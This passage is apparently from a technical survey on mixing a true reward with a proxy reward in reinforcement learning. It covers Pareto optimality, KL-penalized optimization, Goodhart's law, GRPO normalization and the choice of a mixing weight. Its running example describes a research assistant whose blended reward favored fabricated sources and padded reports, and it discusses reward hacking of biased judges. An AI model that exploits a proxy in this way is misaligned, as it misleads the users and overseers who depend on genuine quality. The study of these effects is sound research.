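| C | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.13 |
| D | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 1.72 |

Equal preferences select B. The preferences in the last column select D because they are inversely proportional to D's two shortfalls. Qiu and colleagues prove that suitable preferences exist for every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not the agent can randomize. Each point on a flat side of the front corresponds to different preferences, so the designer has more control than with a weighted sum.

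A simpler rule uses no preferences and maximizes the smaller of the two returns. Grand-Clément shows that this rule can't reach every Pareto-optimal policy. In the racing game it would never choose A, whose smaller return is 0.

Tchebycheff scalarization requires the designer to know the best achievable true return, which training is usually supposed to find. The method can also waste true reward. With equal preferences, a policy with returns of (7, 6) would tie with B, because its larger shortfall is also 4. Qiu and colleagues guarantee a Pareto-optimal result only when the solution is unique or the designer chooses suitable preferences.

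Finally, the score isn't a sum over steps. If an agent earns (1, 0) on one step and (0, 1) on the next, it reaches an ideal point of (1, 1), but each step by itself falls short on one reward. Standard algorithms rely on adding up rewards, so Qiu and colleagues designed a new one. It trains an extra policy for each reward to estimate the best achievable return, and the data it needs grows roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε. The algorithm works only with randomized policies.

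Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a smooth version of the score:

τ log[exp(v_R(10 − J_R)/τ) + exp(v_P(10 − J_P)/τ)].

For small τ, this is close to the larger weighted shortfall. The smaller shortfall also counts a little, so B now beats the policy at (7, 6). Kubo and colleagues prove that each pair of positive preferences determines a single pair of returns, which is Pareto-optimal and changes continuously with the preferences. Together, these pairs of returns cover the whole front.

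Their algorithm repeatedly optimizes a weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and recalculates the weights each time. In the racing game with equal preferences and τ = 1, the weights at B correspond to λ = 2.72, which favors C, so the next policy moves toward C. As the policy's proxy shortfall shrinks, the proxy weight falls, and the algorithm converges to about (7.6, 6.2), where λ = 2. If λ were fixed at 2, this mixture would be optimal, but so would every other mixture of B and C.

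Kubo and colleagues tried 100 sets of preferences on a problem with four states and two actions. The weighted sum found only corners of the front, while their algorithm covered it much more evenly. Among six methods compared on eight benchmark tasks, theirs had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume and the weighted sum 4.25. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of returns the discovered policies dominate. On expected utility, averaged over many preferences, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping confidence intervals. The proofs cover only small problems with known transitions, and the neural-network version has to estimate the ideal point from data.

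Hypervolume is a poor guide for a designer who values only true reward. With (0, 0) as the reference point, policy B dominates an area of 8 × 6 = 48. Adding D increases the area to 54.75, but adding A leaves it unchanged because A's proxy return is 0.

### Minimum standards for the true reward

Thresholded lexicographic ordering lets the designer set a minimum for one return and then maximize the other. Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, describes how the agent chooses an action:

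1. For each action, the agent estimates the expected true return and the expected proxy return.
2. It replaces any true return above the threshold with the threshold itself, so exceeding the minimum earns no extra credit.
3. It chooses the action with the highest resulting true return, and breaks ties by the highest proxy return.

In the racing game without randomization, a threshold of 4 selects D, a threshold of 6 selects B and a threshold of 9 selects A. A designer may find a threshold easier to set than an exchange rate between the two rewards.

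The method requires that episodes end and that the reward with the threshold arrive only at the end. Otherwise the agent would compare the threshold with its future reward instead of its total reward. The research assistant's expert grade meets both conditions. Most versions also need a separate training run for each threshold. Dornheim avoids this by training a single network that takes the threshold as an input, and reports promising results on a treasure-hunting benchmark and a metal-forming task.

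A threshold higher than any achievable true return gives the true reward absolute priority, so the proxy only breaks ties. But a neural network's return estimates are rarely exactly equal, so the proxy would have almost no influence, and learning would be nearly as hard as with a proxy weight of zero.

### When missed compromises matter

If only the true reward matters, the designer wants A, which an exact optimizer finds at a proxy weight of zero. A weighted sum can't select D, but this doesn't matter because D loses 5.5 points of true return. A proxy weight of zero guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, which can reduce only proxy return and so doesn't matter either.

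Pareto optimality does little to prevent the loss of true reward, since C is Pareto-optimal and earns none. The theorem is still useful for diagnosing training. An exact optimizer with positive weights never selects a dominated policy, so if a trained policy scores lower on both returns than another policy the same network could have learned, training missed the optimum. This test works even when normalization or missing grades make the effective λ uncertain.

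Missed compromises can matter when the proxy has value of its own. For example, the judge might measure clarity, which readers appreciate whether or not an expert approves the report. If each point of clarity is always worth the same amount of expert approval, setting λ to that amount makes the weighted sum represent the designer's goal exactly, and D is never the best choice. D can be best only if the designer rules out randomization and that amount varies, for instance because there is a minimum standard.

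The criticism also applies to designers who adjust λ to get an intermediate policy. Suppose a designer wants as much proxy return as possible with a true return of at least 4. Every value of λ yields either B, whose true return is much higher than necessary, or C, whose true return is zero. If randomization is acceptable, an equal mixture of B and C gives (4, 8). Otherwise, D is the best choice, and finding it requires a method such as Tchebycheff scalarization or a threshold.

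### When the true reward cannot be optimized directly

So far we have assumed that the designer can get A by setting the proxy weight to zero. Sparse true rewards can make this impossible. Suppose training fails for any λ below 1, because the learner receives too little guidance, but finds the exact optimum at λ = 1 and above. The designer then cannot get A. Under exact optimization the true return never rises with λ, so the best choice is the lowest weight that works, λ = 1. This gives B, with a true return of 8.

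Now suppose there is also a policy E with returns of (8.6, 4). No weight selects E, because it lies slightly inside the edge from A to B. E has 0.6 points more true return than B, and a designer who doesn't have A can't get the same result by mixing A and B. So missing a compromise like E can matter even to someone who values only the true reward.

Because B is optimal at λ = 1, a policy's true return can exceed B's by at most the proxy return it gives up relative to B. For E, this limit is 2 points.

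It is also doubtful that the alternative methods would find E. Tchebycheff scalarization ranks E above B only if the learner's estimates distinguish a true shortfall of 1.4 from one of 2. A threshold of 8.5 selects E over B only if the estimates show that E meets it and B does not. A learner that can't learn from the true reward at low λ probably can't estimate the true return that accurately, and neither method gives it more information about the true reward.

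If training doesn't reach the optimum at any weight, the coverage theorems don't describe the policies it produces. A larger proxy weight may then lead to more true reward, as it did for the research assistant. The designer can treat the weight as a training setting, train at several weights and keep the policy with the highest measured true return. This doesn't require covering the front, and the final choice doesn't depend on the proxy return.

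Choosing between policies takes far fewer grades than training one. A hundred pass-or-fail grades per policy are enough to detect a difference of 0.30 between two pass rates, but not a difference of 0.05. The highest of several measured pass rates is probably partly due to luck, so the designer needs fresh grades to estimate the chosen policy's true pass rate.

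## What changes when optimization is limited or regularized?

If training penalizes moving away from a starting policy, the optimal policy changes smoothly with the proxy weight, and a small positive weight can raise the true return. Many developers of language models use such a penalty. Their training maximizes

J_R(π) + λJ_P(π) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it. The KL divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over the answers y that π produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that were rare under π₀.

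If we treat a whole answer as a single action, the optimal policy for a given prompt has a closed form:

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) exp[(R(y) + λP(y))/β] / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this formula through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the objective shows that any policy π scores

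β log Z − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero for π_λ and negative for every other policy, so π_λ is the only optimum.

Agents that act over many steps can use a similar formula in each state. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the update for a weighted sum. The update divides the weighted sum of Q-values by a temperature, which plays the role of β, and multiplies the current policy by the exponential of the result. Because the current policy replaces π₀, the penalty limits each update, but many updates can still add up to a large change.

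### From jumps to slopes

Suppose the research assistant can give three answers to a prompt and initially picks each with equal probability. The expert grades them R = (1, 0.5, 0), and the automatic judge scores them P = (0.8, 1, 0). Without a penalty, the blend-optimal policy always gives the first answer when λ is below 2.5 (w = 0.71) and always gives the second when λ is above 2.5, so the true return drops abruptly from 1 to 0.5.

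With a penalty, the odds of the first answer over the second are exp[(0.5 − 0.2λ)/β]. At β = 0.5, they fall gradually from 2.7:1 at λ = 0 to 1:1 at λ = 2.5. The penalty turns the jump at the breakpoint into a slope, which is steeper when β is smaller. At β = 0.01, the first answer's share falls from 90% to 10% between λ = 2.39 and λ = 2.61, which would look like a jump if the weights tested were widely spaced.

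### The cost of a small weight is quadratic

Let V(π) = J_R(π) − β KL(π‖π₀) be the penalized true return, and let π* be the policy that maximizes it, which is π_λ at λ = 0. The identity in the proof then gives the exact loss for any policy:

V(π*) − V(π) = β KL(π‖π*).

To see how this loss grows with the weight, raise λ by a small amount δ. Each answer's probability is multiplied by about 1 + δ(P(y) − J_P)/β, so answers that the judge scores above the policy's average become more likely. The proxy return therefore rises at the rate Var(P)/β, where the variance is taken over the current policy's answers. Since π_λ maximizes V + λJ_P, a small change in policy leaves that sum unchanged to first order. V must therefore fall λ times as fast as J_P rises, at the rate λVar(P)/β. Adding this up from zero to a small λ gives a loss of about

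λ²Var(P)/(2β).

In the example with β = 0.5, this approximation gives 0.0007 at λ = 0.1, and the exact loss is 0.0006. At λ = 0.5 it gives 0.017, compared with an exact 0.011. By λ = 3 it is far too high, at 0.60 compared with 0.13, because the policy has almost stopped giving the third answer and the judge's scores vary much less. A bound that holds at every λ follows from the fact that a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range:

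loss ≤ λ²(P_max − P_min)²/(8β).

Without a penalty, an exact optimizer loses no true reward until the weight on P reaches the first breakpoint. With the penalty, any positive weight on P causes some loss (unless P is the same for every answer), but halving a small weight reduces the loss to about a quarter.

These are losses in V, which can differ from losses in true return. Similarly, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that a learning algorithm that does well on the penalized objective may not do well on the reward alone.

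### Why the true return can rise at first

The same small change in probabilities shows what happens to the true return. It changes with λ at the rate

Cov(R, P)/β,

where the covariance is again taken over the current policy's answers. If the answers that the judge prefers also tend to get better grades from the expert, more proxy weight raises the true return.

In the example, the covariance is 0.043 at λ = 0, so the true return initially rises by 0.085 per unit of λ. Both rewards rank the third answer last, and the proxy helps by reducing that answer's share from 9% at λ = 0 to 4% at λ = 0.5. As that answer becomes rarer, the mismatch between the rewards on the other two answers matters more. The covariance reaches zero near λ = 0.67, where the true return peaks at 0.812. Above λ = 1.65, the true return is lower than at λ = 0.

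This covariance depends on the policy, as does the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues measure under a base policy. It must be computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, because the penalized policy moves probability only between answers to the same prompt. A judge that scores easy prompts high and hard ones low may correlate well with the expert overall without helping the policy choose a better answer.

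The proof that more proxy weight never raises the true return compares returns under the objective being maximized. With a KL penalty, it therefore applies to V, the true return minus the KL cost, instead of J_R, the true return alone. V can never rise with λ, but J_R can, so a rise in true return across a series of penalized runs doesn't necessarily mean the optimizer has failed.

The table also includes two runs that use only the true reward but have a weaker KL penalty. To make the runs comparable, the last column uses the same KL penalty coefficient for all of them.

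| λ | β | True return | KL from reference | True return − 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.27 | 0.654 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.811 | 0.34 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 0.41 | 0.521 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.820 | 0.34 | 0.652 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.66 | 0.597 |

The gain at λ = 0.5 came from stronger optimization. Adding the proxy made the combined reward larger relative to the penalty, so the policy moved farther from the reference. Optimizing the true reward alone with β = 0.43 moves the policy the same distance and gives a true reward of 0.820, compared with 0.811 at λ = 0.5. Reducing β to 0.25 raises it to 0.925.

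No policy with the same KL as π*, the optimal policy for the true reward alone, has a higher true return. Such a policy would have a higher V, which is impossible because π* maximizes V. In a series of runs at fixed β, the proxy changes both the direction in which the policy moves and how far it moves. To separate these effects, a researcher can record each run's KL and compare the run with zero-weight runs at several values of β.

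The way the researcher writes the blend can determine whether adding the proxy raises or lowers the true return. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the objective R + λP raised the true return from 0.788 to 0.811. The same ratio of weights can be written as (1−w)R + wP with w = 1/3, but optimizing that objective with β still at 0.5 lowers the true return to 0.743. The same β has a stronger effect when the weights sum to 1. In that form, a small proxy weight raises the true return only if Cov(R, P) is greater than Var(R).

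### Weakening the penalty at a fixed weight

Training can also become stronger while the proxy weight stays the same. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs that have true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and spurious scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The reference policy produces each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. A blend of 60% true reward and 40% spurious score comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It is highest for the third output, which is rare and bad, like the assistant's blend that favored fabricated sources.

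With these numbers, the closed form gives a true return of 0.862 at β = 0.035, up from 0.743 for the reference policy, mostly because the optimized policy rarely produces the second output. As β falls further, the third output becomes more likely, and the true return drops to 0.784 at β = 0.01 and 0.555 at β = 0.005. The same blend can raise or lower true return depending on the penalty, even when most of its weight is on the true reward.

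As optimization of a proxy gets stronger, the expected true reward can change direction more than once, even if the true reward is bounded. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that boundedness is enough to guarantee at most one turning point, but a case with four answers is a counterexample. Suppose the answers have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and relative frequencies under the reference policy of 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁸. As β falls, the policy concentrates on each answer in turn, so the expected true reward rises, falls and rises again. A designer who sees it decline therefore can't be sure that the decline will continue.

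*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under a condition on how much policies differ in quality, optimizing some proxy weakly enough can improve on the starting policy, however little information the proxy carries about the true reward. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. But the proof only shows that such a proxy and optimization strength exist, so it doesn't show a designer where to stop.

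Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Someone has compared M pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy with a KL of at most K can then improve on the reference policy by at most

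σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving farther cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which answers are better. The designer should therefore let K grow roughly as log(pM). Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6.

An experiment tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and smaller proxy models trained on its comparisons. For each prompt, it sampled up to 8,192 answers and selected the one that the proxy scored highest. For the smallest proxy model, the highest true reward reached followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). √M and M fitted much worse. The experiment did not train a policy or use human judgments. The limit assumes that all information about quality comes from the comparisons,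 so including expert grades in a blend could raise it.

### A geometric account of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why the true reward often rises before it falls when a policy is optimized for a proxy. They use the polytope of expected visit counts, in which each reward defines a direction. They analyze steepest ascent, which always changes the policy in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest.

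1. From a starting policy inside the polytope, the path runs straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the true return rises.
2. When the path hits the boundary, it can't continue in that direction. It turns and follows the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.
3. Along the boundary, the true return may keep rising or begin to fall. Each further turn brings another risk of a fall.

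For the assistant's three answers, the polytope is a triangle with one answer at each corner and the starting policy at its center. When only the judge's score is optimized, the third answer first becomes rarer, and the true return rises from 0.50 to 0.72. Once the policy reaches the side where the third answer has probability zero, the judge's score can rise only by replacing the first answer with the second, so the true return falls back to 0.50.

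Blending the true reward into the proxy reduces the angle between the reward being optimized and the true reward. In this triangle, the path turns toward the worse of the two remaining answers when that angle exceeds 30°. The angle crosses 30° at the breakpoint, λ = 2.5.

| Reward optimized | Angle from true reward | True return at the side | True return at the end | True return with early stopping |
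|---|---|---|---|---|
| R alone | 0° | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| R + 0.5P | 14° | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| R + P | 21° | 0.77 | 1 | 0.77 |
| R + 3P | 31° | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| P alone | 41° | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The last column applies the early-stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derive. The designer chooses an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the true reward and the training reward. Training stops once the training reward gained per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times its value on an unobstructed path. Below this threshold, the angle between the path and the training reward exceeds 90° − θ, so continuing would lower some possible true reward within θ of the training reward.

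The rule protects against the worst true reward that θ allows, so it can stop training too early. For R + P in the table, it stops at 0.77, although continuing would reach 1. For R + 0.5P, the angle is smaller, and the rule correctly lets training continue. A lower proxy weight therefore reduces the risk of a decline and allows more optimization before the rule stops training.

The experiments in Karwowski and colleagues are directly relevant to fixed blends, because every proxy in them is one. The researchers drew two random rewards, R₀ and R₁, treated R₀ as the true reward and trained on (1−t)R₀ + tR₁ for different values of t. The environments included grids, trees and random transition tables with up to 512 states. They varied the strength of optimization in two ways, one of which was a bonus for random behavior. (For a single choice, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform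 reference policy.)

The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Larger angles θ between the proxy and true rewards were associated with larger declines (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34). Early stopping prevented every decline, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. A designer would also have to estimate θ, for example from expert grades. If the estimate is too low, the true return can fall as far as it would without early stopping.

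### Training, selection and prompting

Developers can also optimize a proxy without training the model, by selecting among several of its answers or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares these methods in an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
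| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The KL-penalized optimum represents weight training, with 1/β rising from 0 to 20. Selection draws up to 4,096 outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Prompting can shift probability only by a limited amount along one fixed direction, with output a at one end and output e at the other. The calculation uses no language model, and Wahi warns that real prompts may not behave this way.

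The base policy has a true return of 0.3085. With proxy A, weight training raises it to 0.666 and then lowers it to 0.398. Selection raises it to 0.680 and then lowers it to 0.100, because with enough draws it almost always picks output e. Prompting ends at 0.603, since its limit leaves only 11% of the probability on e.

With proxy B, weight training and selection lower the true return from the start. Prompting also does badly, ending with a true return of 0.042 and 92% of the probability on output a. The limit on prompting protected it from a rare error but not from a common one. The results therefore don't establish a safety ranking of the three methods, especially since each stops at a different point.

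The covariance formula explains how the weight-training curves begin. Under the base policy, the covariance with the true reward is 0.103 for proxy A and −0.028 for proxy B. Wahi optimizes each proxy alone, but we can use the same numbers to find the best output for a blend. Output c is best until λ = 4 (w = 0.8) with proxy A, where e replaces it, and until λ = 18 (w = 0.95) with proxy B, where a replaces it. Proxy A thus looks better on the base policy's outputs, but under strong optimization it becomes harmful at a lower weight.

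Weakly optimizing a blend with proxy B also raises the true return if λ is below about 4, even though optimizing proxy B alone lowers it. As β falls from a very high value, the true return initially changes in proportion to Var(R) + λCov(R, P), which is 0.115 − 0.028λ and therefore positive at those weights.

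## Why can a positive proxy weight help a learner?

A proxy can help a learner by giving it information that its data on the true reward doesn't provide. An exact optimizer doesn't need this help, so no positive weight can improve its true return. Practitioners use positive weights anyway. According to *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, by Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly design rewards by hand, which can introduce bias.

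A positive proxy weight can help when the objective includes a KL penalty, because the proxy can then raise the true return even at the exact optimum. It can also help in two cases where data is limited. If every attempt the learner samples earns the same true reward, true reward alone gives the learner nothing to reinforce. If an expert grades only a few episodes, chance can hide the differences between policies.

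### When every attempt earns the same true reward

At the start of training, 91% of the research assistant's groups of eight reports contain no successful report. The automatic judge still gives the failed reports different scores, so any positive weight on those scores gives GRPO something to reinforce.

This helps if the judge prefers failed reports that come closer to succeeding. Suppose training on its scores raises the chance of getting each of the twenty steps right from 0.8 to 0.9. The success rate then rises from about 1% to 12% (0.9²⁰), and the share of groups without a success falls to 35%. From then on, the expert's grades can guide most updates.

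The size of the weight may matter less than a designer expects. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If every report in a group fails, its blended rewards are just w times the judge's scores, and report i receives the signal

(wPᵢ − wP̄)/(wσ_P) = (Pᵢ − P̄)/σ_P,

where P̄ and σ_P are the mean and standard deviation of the judge's scores in the group. The weight cancels, so w = 0.01 and w = 0.99 produce the same update. The same happens if every report succeeds. At a success rate of 90%, this is true of 43% of groups, and the judge alone decides which of their reports to reinforce. A biased judge can therefore regain influence as the assistant improves, even at a small fixed weight. Methods that only subtract the mean keep the factor w.

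Sampling more attempts would produce more groups with a success, but learning could still be slow. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradients without any sampling noise. In the simplest case, the policy stores a separate number, called a logit, for each output and converts these numbers into probabilities. Training changes an output's logit at the rate

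probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward).

A rare success therefore has little effect on the policy, however large its reward. Shang and colleagues also cite an earlier result that if a reward varies little across the policy's outputs, the objective is nearly flat and policy gradients make slow progress.

In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate how long the delay can be. Their agent chooses a number and earns a reward only if the number is close to a target. The delay depends on d, the agent's initial distance from the target divided by the target's effective width. This width combines how close a choice must be to earn the reward with how random the agent's choices are.

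In the basic version of the task, the learning time grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d² when the starting distance d is large. By the paper's formula, an agent that starts six widths from the target takes over 100,000 times as long to get within a tenth of a width as one that starts three widths away. If the reward instead falls with the squared distance from the target, the time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and the agent that starts six widths away takes only about 20% longer. A proxy that measures progress toward the target can therefore make learning practical when the agent starts far away.

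A dense reward can trap the learner if it favors a different choice from the true reward. Vastola and colleagues also consider an agent that earns a dense reward for saving effort, and this reward is highest when the agent chooses zero. The combined reward can then have two local optima, one near the target and one near zero, which they call quitting. An agent that starts near zero can get stuck there even if the target gives a higher total reward. So a proxy can reduce the learner's true return even at a weight where the blend-optimal policy loses almost no true return.

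In the basic task, the two optima can coexist only if the effective width is less than about 38% of the distance from zero to the target. An agent that explores widely at first therefore avoids the quitting optimum and can narrow its choices once closer to the target. In simulations, agents that narrowed their choices too early got stuck. The paper studies such training schedules and does not vary a proxy weight, but its reward has the same form as a blend of sparse and dense rewards.

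### Errors that speed up learning

Shang and colleagues prove that a wrong reward can also produce faster learning than the true one. The reason is that policy gradients favor outputs that are already common. Suppose a policy has 81 possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | −1 |
| Each of 79 bad outputs | 1% | −1 | −1 |

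The average true reward is −0.62. If we train on the true reward, the best output's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre output's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The mediocre output gains most of the probability, and the best output's probability falls at first. Once nearly all the probability is on one output, the gradient almost vanishes and learning stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

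The proxy in the table gives the mediocre output the same reward as the bad ones. Only the best output then earns an above-average reward, so its probability rises from the start.

In a blend, the mediocre output's reward is 0.8 − 1.8w, which is below 1 at every weight. An exact optimizer therefore chooses the best output whatever the weight, but the weight does affect the learner. With these numbers, the mediocre output's logit initially rises faster than the best output's for any w below about 0.92. A positive weight below that should still shorten the stall, because it widens the gap between the best and mediocre rewards.

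This proxy helps by removing partial credit, whereas most dense proxies add it. To test partial credit, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. If the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. If it initially met the two constraints about equally often, either reward tended to work well.

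In some cases with very unequal starting rates, however, the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. The theorem covers only a single prompt and exact gradients, so it shows a risk but can't be used to predict which reward will work better for a given model.

Predicting the effect of a proxy's errors is also difficult in practice. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They then adjusted a standard accuracy measure so that it ignored wrong rankings among low-scoring answers, which should do little harm. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4. (A further reward model stood in for the true reward.)

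### When a stronger signal outweighs misalignment

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) derives an exact condition for a simpler training method called success conditioning. A developer collects a policy's episodes and trains the policy to imitate the successful ones. Many language-model developers do this when they fine-tune a model on its own correct answers.

The method improves a policy very little when the policy's actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, a policy chooses two actions equally often, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The first action produces 49.5% of the policy's successes and the second produces 50.5%, so the new policy chooses them in those proportions. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is only 1% of the possible improvement.

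Russo defines action-influence, I, as the variance of the success rates across the policy's actions, divided by the square of their mean. Here it is (0.005/0.5)² = 0.0001, which is also the relative improvement. If the developer keeps the episodes that succeed according to a proxy instead, the true improvement is multiplied by

√(I_P/I_R) × ρ.

Let I_P and I_R be the action-influence under the proxy and the true reward, and let ρ be the correlation between the actions' proxy and true success rates. The proxy helps if ρ√(I_P/I_R) is greater than 1. Suppose a proxy accepts the two actions 40% and 60% of the time, so I_P = (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04. If I_R = 0.0001 and ρ = 1, the improvement is √400 = 20 times as large as with the true reward alone, and the new policy has a success rate of 0.501.

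Both factors can depend on how a designer defines success. Russo considers 100 actions with rewards between 0 and 1. One has an average reward of 0.9, and its rewards are nearly always close to that. The other 99 each have an average reward of 0.5, but their rewards are often near 0 or 1. The policy starts by choosing all 100 equally often, which gives an average reward of 0.504.

The proxy counts an episode as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold. To get rough numbers, we can give all 99 ordinary actions the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), from the middle of the range Russo uses.

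| Success criterion | Pass rate of the best action | Pass rate of the others | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (succeed with probability equal to the reward) | 90% | 50% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

The threshold of 0.8 separates the best action from the others more sharply than the true reward does, so it produces a larger improvement. The threshold of 0.99 favors the volatile actions, and the policy gets worse.

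For a blend, the developer could count each episode as a success with probability (1−w)R + wP, and the blend would replace the proxy in Russo's formula. The formula describes one round of exact success conditioning and doesn't cover the effects of having few successes to imitate.

### The best weight for a given number of grades

If an expert grades only a few episodes, the proxy can help by reducing noise. Suppose the designer wants to estimate one policy's expected true return, and individual true returns have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of n grades then has a variance of s² = 0.25/n. The judge has scored so many reports that its average has negligible variance, but it has a bias of b = 0.1. With weights of 1−w on the expert's average and w on the judge's, the expected squared error is

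(1−w)²s² + w²b².

This is lowest at

w = s²/(s² + b²), or equivalently λ = s²/b².

Adding grades reduces s² but not b², so it also lowers the best proxy weight. The table gives squared errors in ten-thousandths.

| Grades n | Best proxy weight | Error at the best weight | Error at w = 0.5 | Error of grades alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 27 | 6.3 |
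| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 25 | 1.0 |

With 25 grades, a weight of 0.5 on the judge halves the squared error. With 2,500 grades, the same weight makes the squared error about 25 times that of the grades alone. In general, a positive weight w on the judge improves the estimate if w is less than 2s²/(s² + b²), so a weight of 0.5 helps only with fewer than 75 grades.

A bias that all policies share cancels when training compares them, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The relevant b is therefore the difference between the judge's errors on the policies being compared.

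That difference can be much larger than the average bias. The judge underrates careful research by 0.10 and overrates padded research by 0.35, so b is 0.45 when comparing them. With 100 grades for each policy and the same standard deviation as before, s² for the difference is 0.005. The best weight is then 0.005/(0.005 + 0.2025), or about 0.02. A designer who calibrates the judge only on its average error could choose 0.20 instead.

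### Three theories of the mixing weight

Researchers have analyzed the same trade-off in three related settings. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) study a classifier trained on a few examples from the target domain, where it will be used, and many from a different source domain. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the average errors on the two sets. The target examples correspond to expert grades and the source examples to judge scores.

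If w is the weight on the source data, their bound on the extra target error is, up to constants,

√(d[(1−w)²/m_T + w²/m_S]) + wA.

Here m_T and m_S are the numbers of target and source examples, d measures how flexible the classifiers are, and A measures how much the domains differ. The first term is the noise from limited data, and the second is the bias from using source data. A higher weight on plentiful source data reduces the noise but adds bias.

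Once m_T reaches d/A², the best weight for this bound is zero, however much source data there is. Raising w slightly from zero reduces the noise term at the rate √(d/m_T) and increases the bias term at the rate A, so it helps only if √(d/m_T) is larger than A. More flexible models therefore need more target examples before source data stops helping. In the estimation example, the best weight never reaches zero, because a small weight adds only w²b² to the squared error through bias.

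In an example with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. With 10,000 source examples, their formula gives a best source weight of 0.73 for 1,000 target examples and 0.27 for 2,500. The researchers also trained classifiers to label clothing reviews as positive or negative, using reviews of other products as source data. The bound was too loose to predict the error rates, but the weight that minimized it gave a low test error.

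Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, consider a learner that chooses one action at a time and observes only that action's cost. One of their settings closely resembles the research assistant's: a translation system has a fixed number of professional translations and a growing amount of user feedback, which is an imperfect proxy for quality. The central term in their bound is

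[wΔ + 2W(w)] / [(1−w) + wα].

W(w) is the noise, Δ measures how misleading the feedback can be, and α measures how strongly the feedback responds to true quality. Putting more weight on the feedback reduces noise if feedback is plentiful, but it also adds bias through Δ. The same denominator appeared earlier in the effective weight on the error of a proxy with a different scale.

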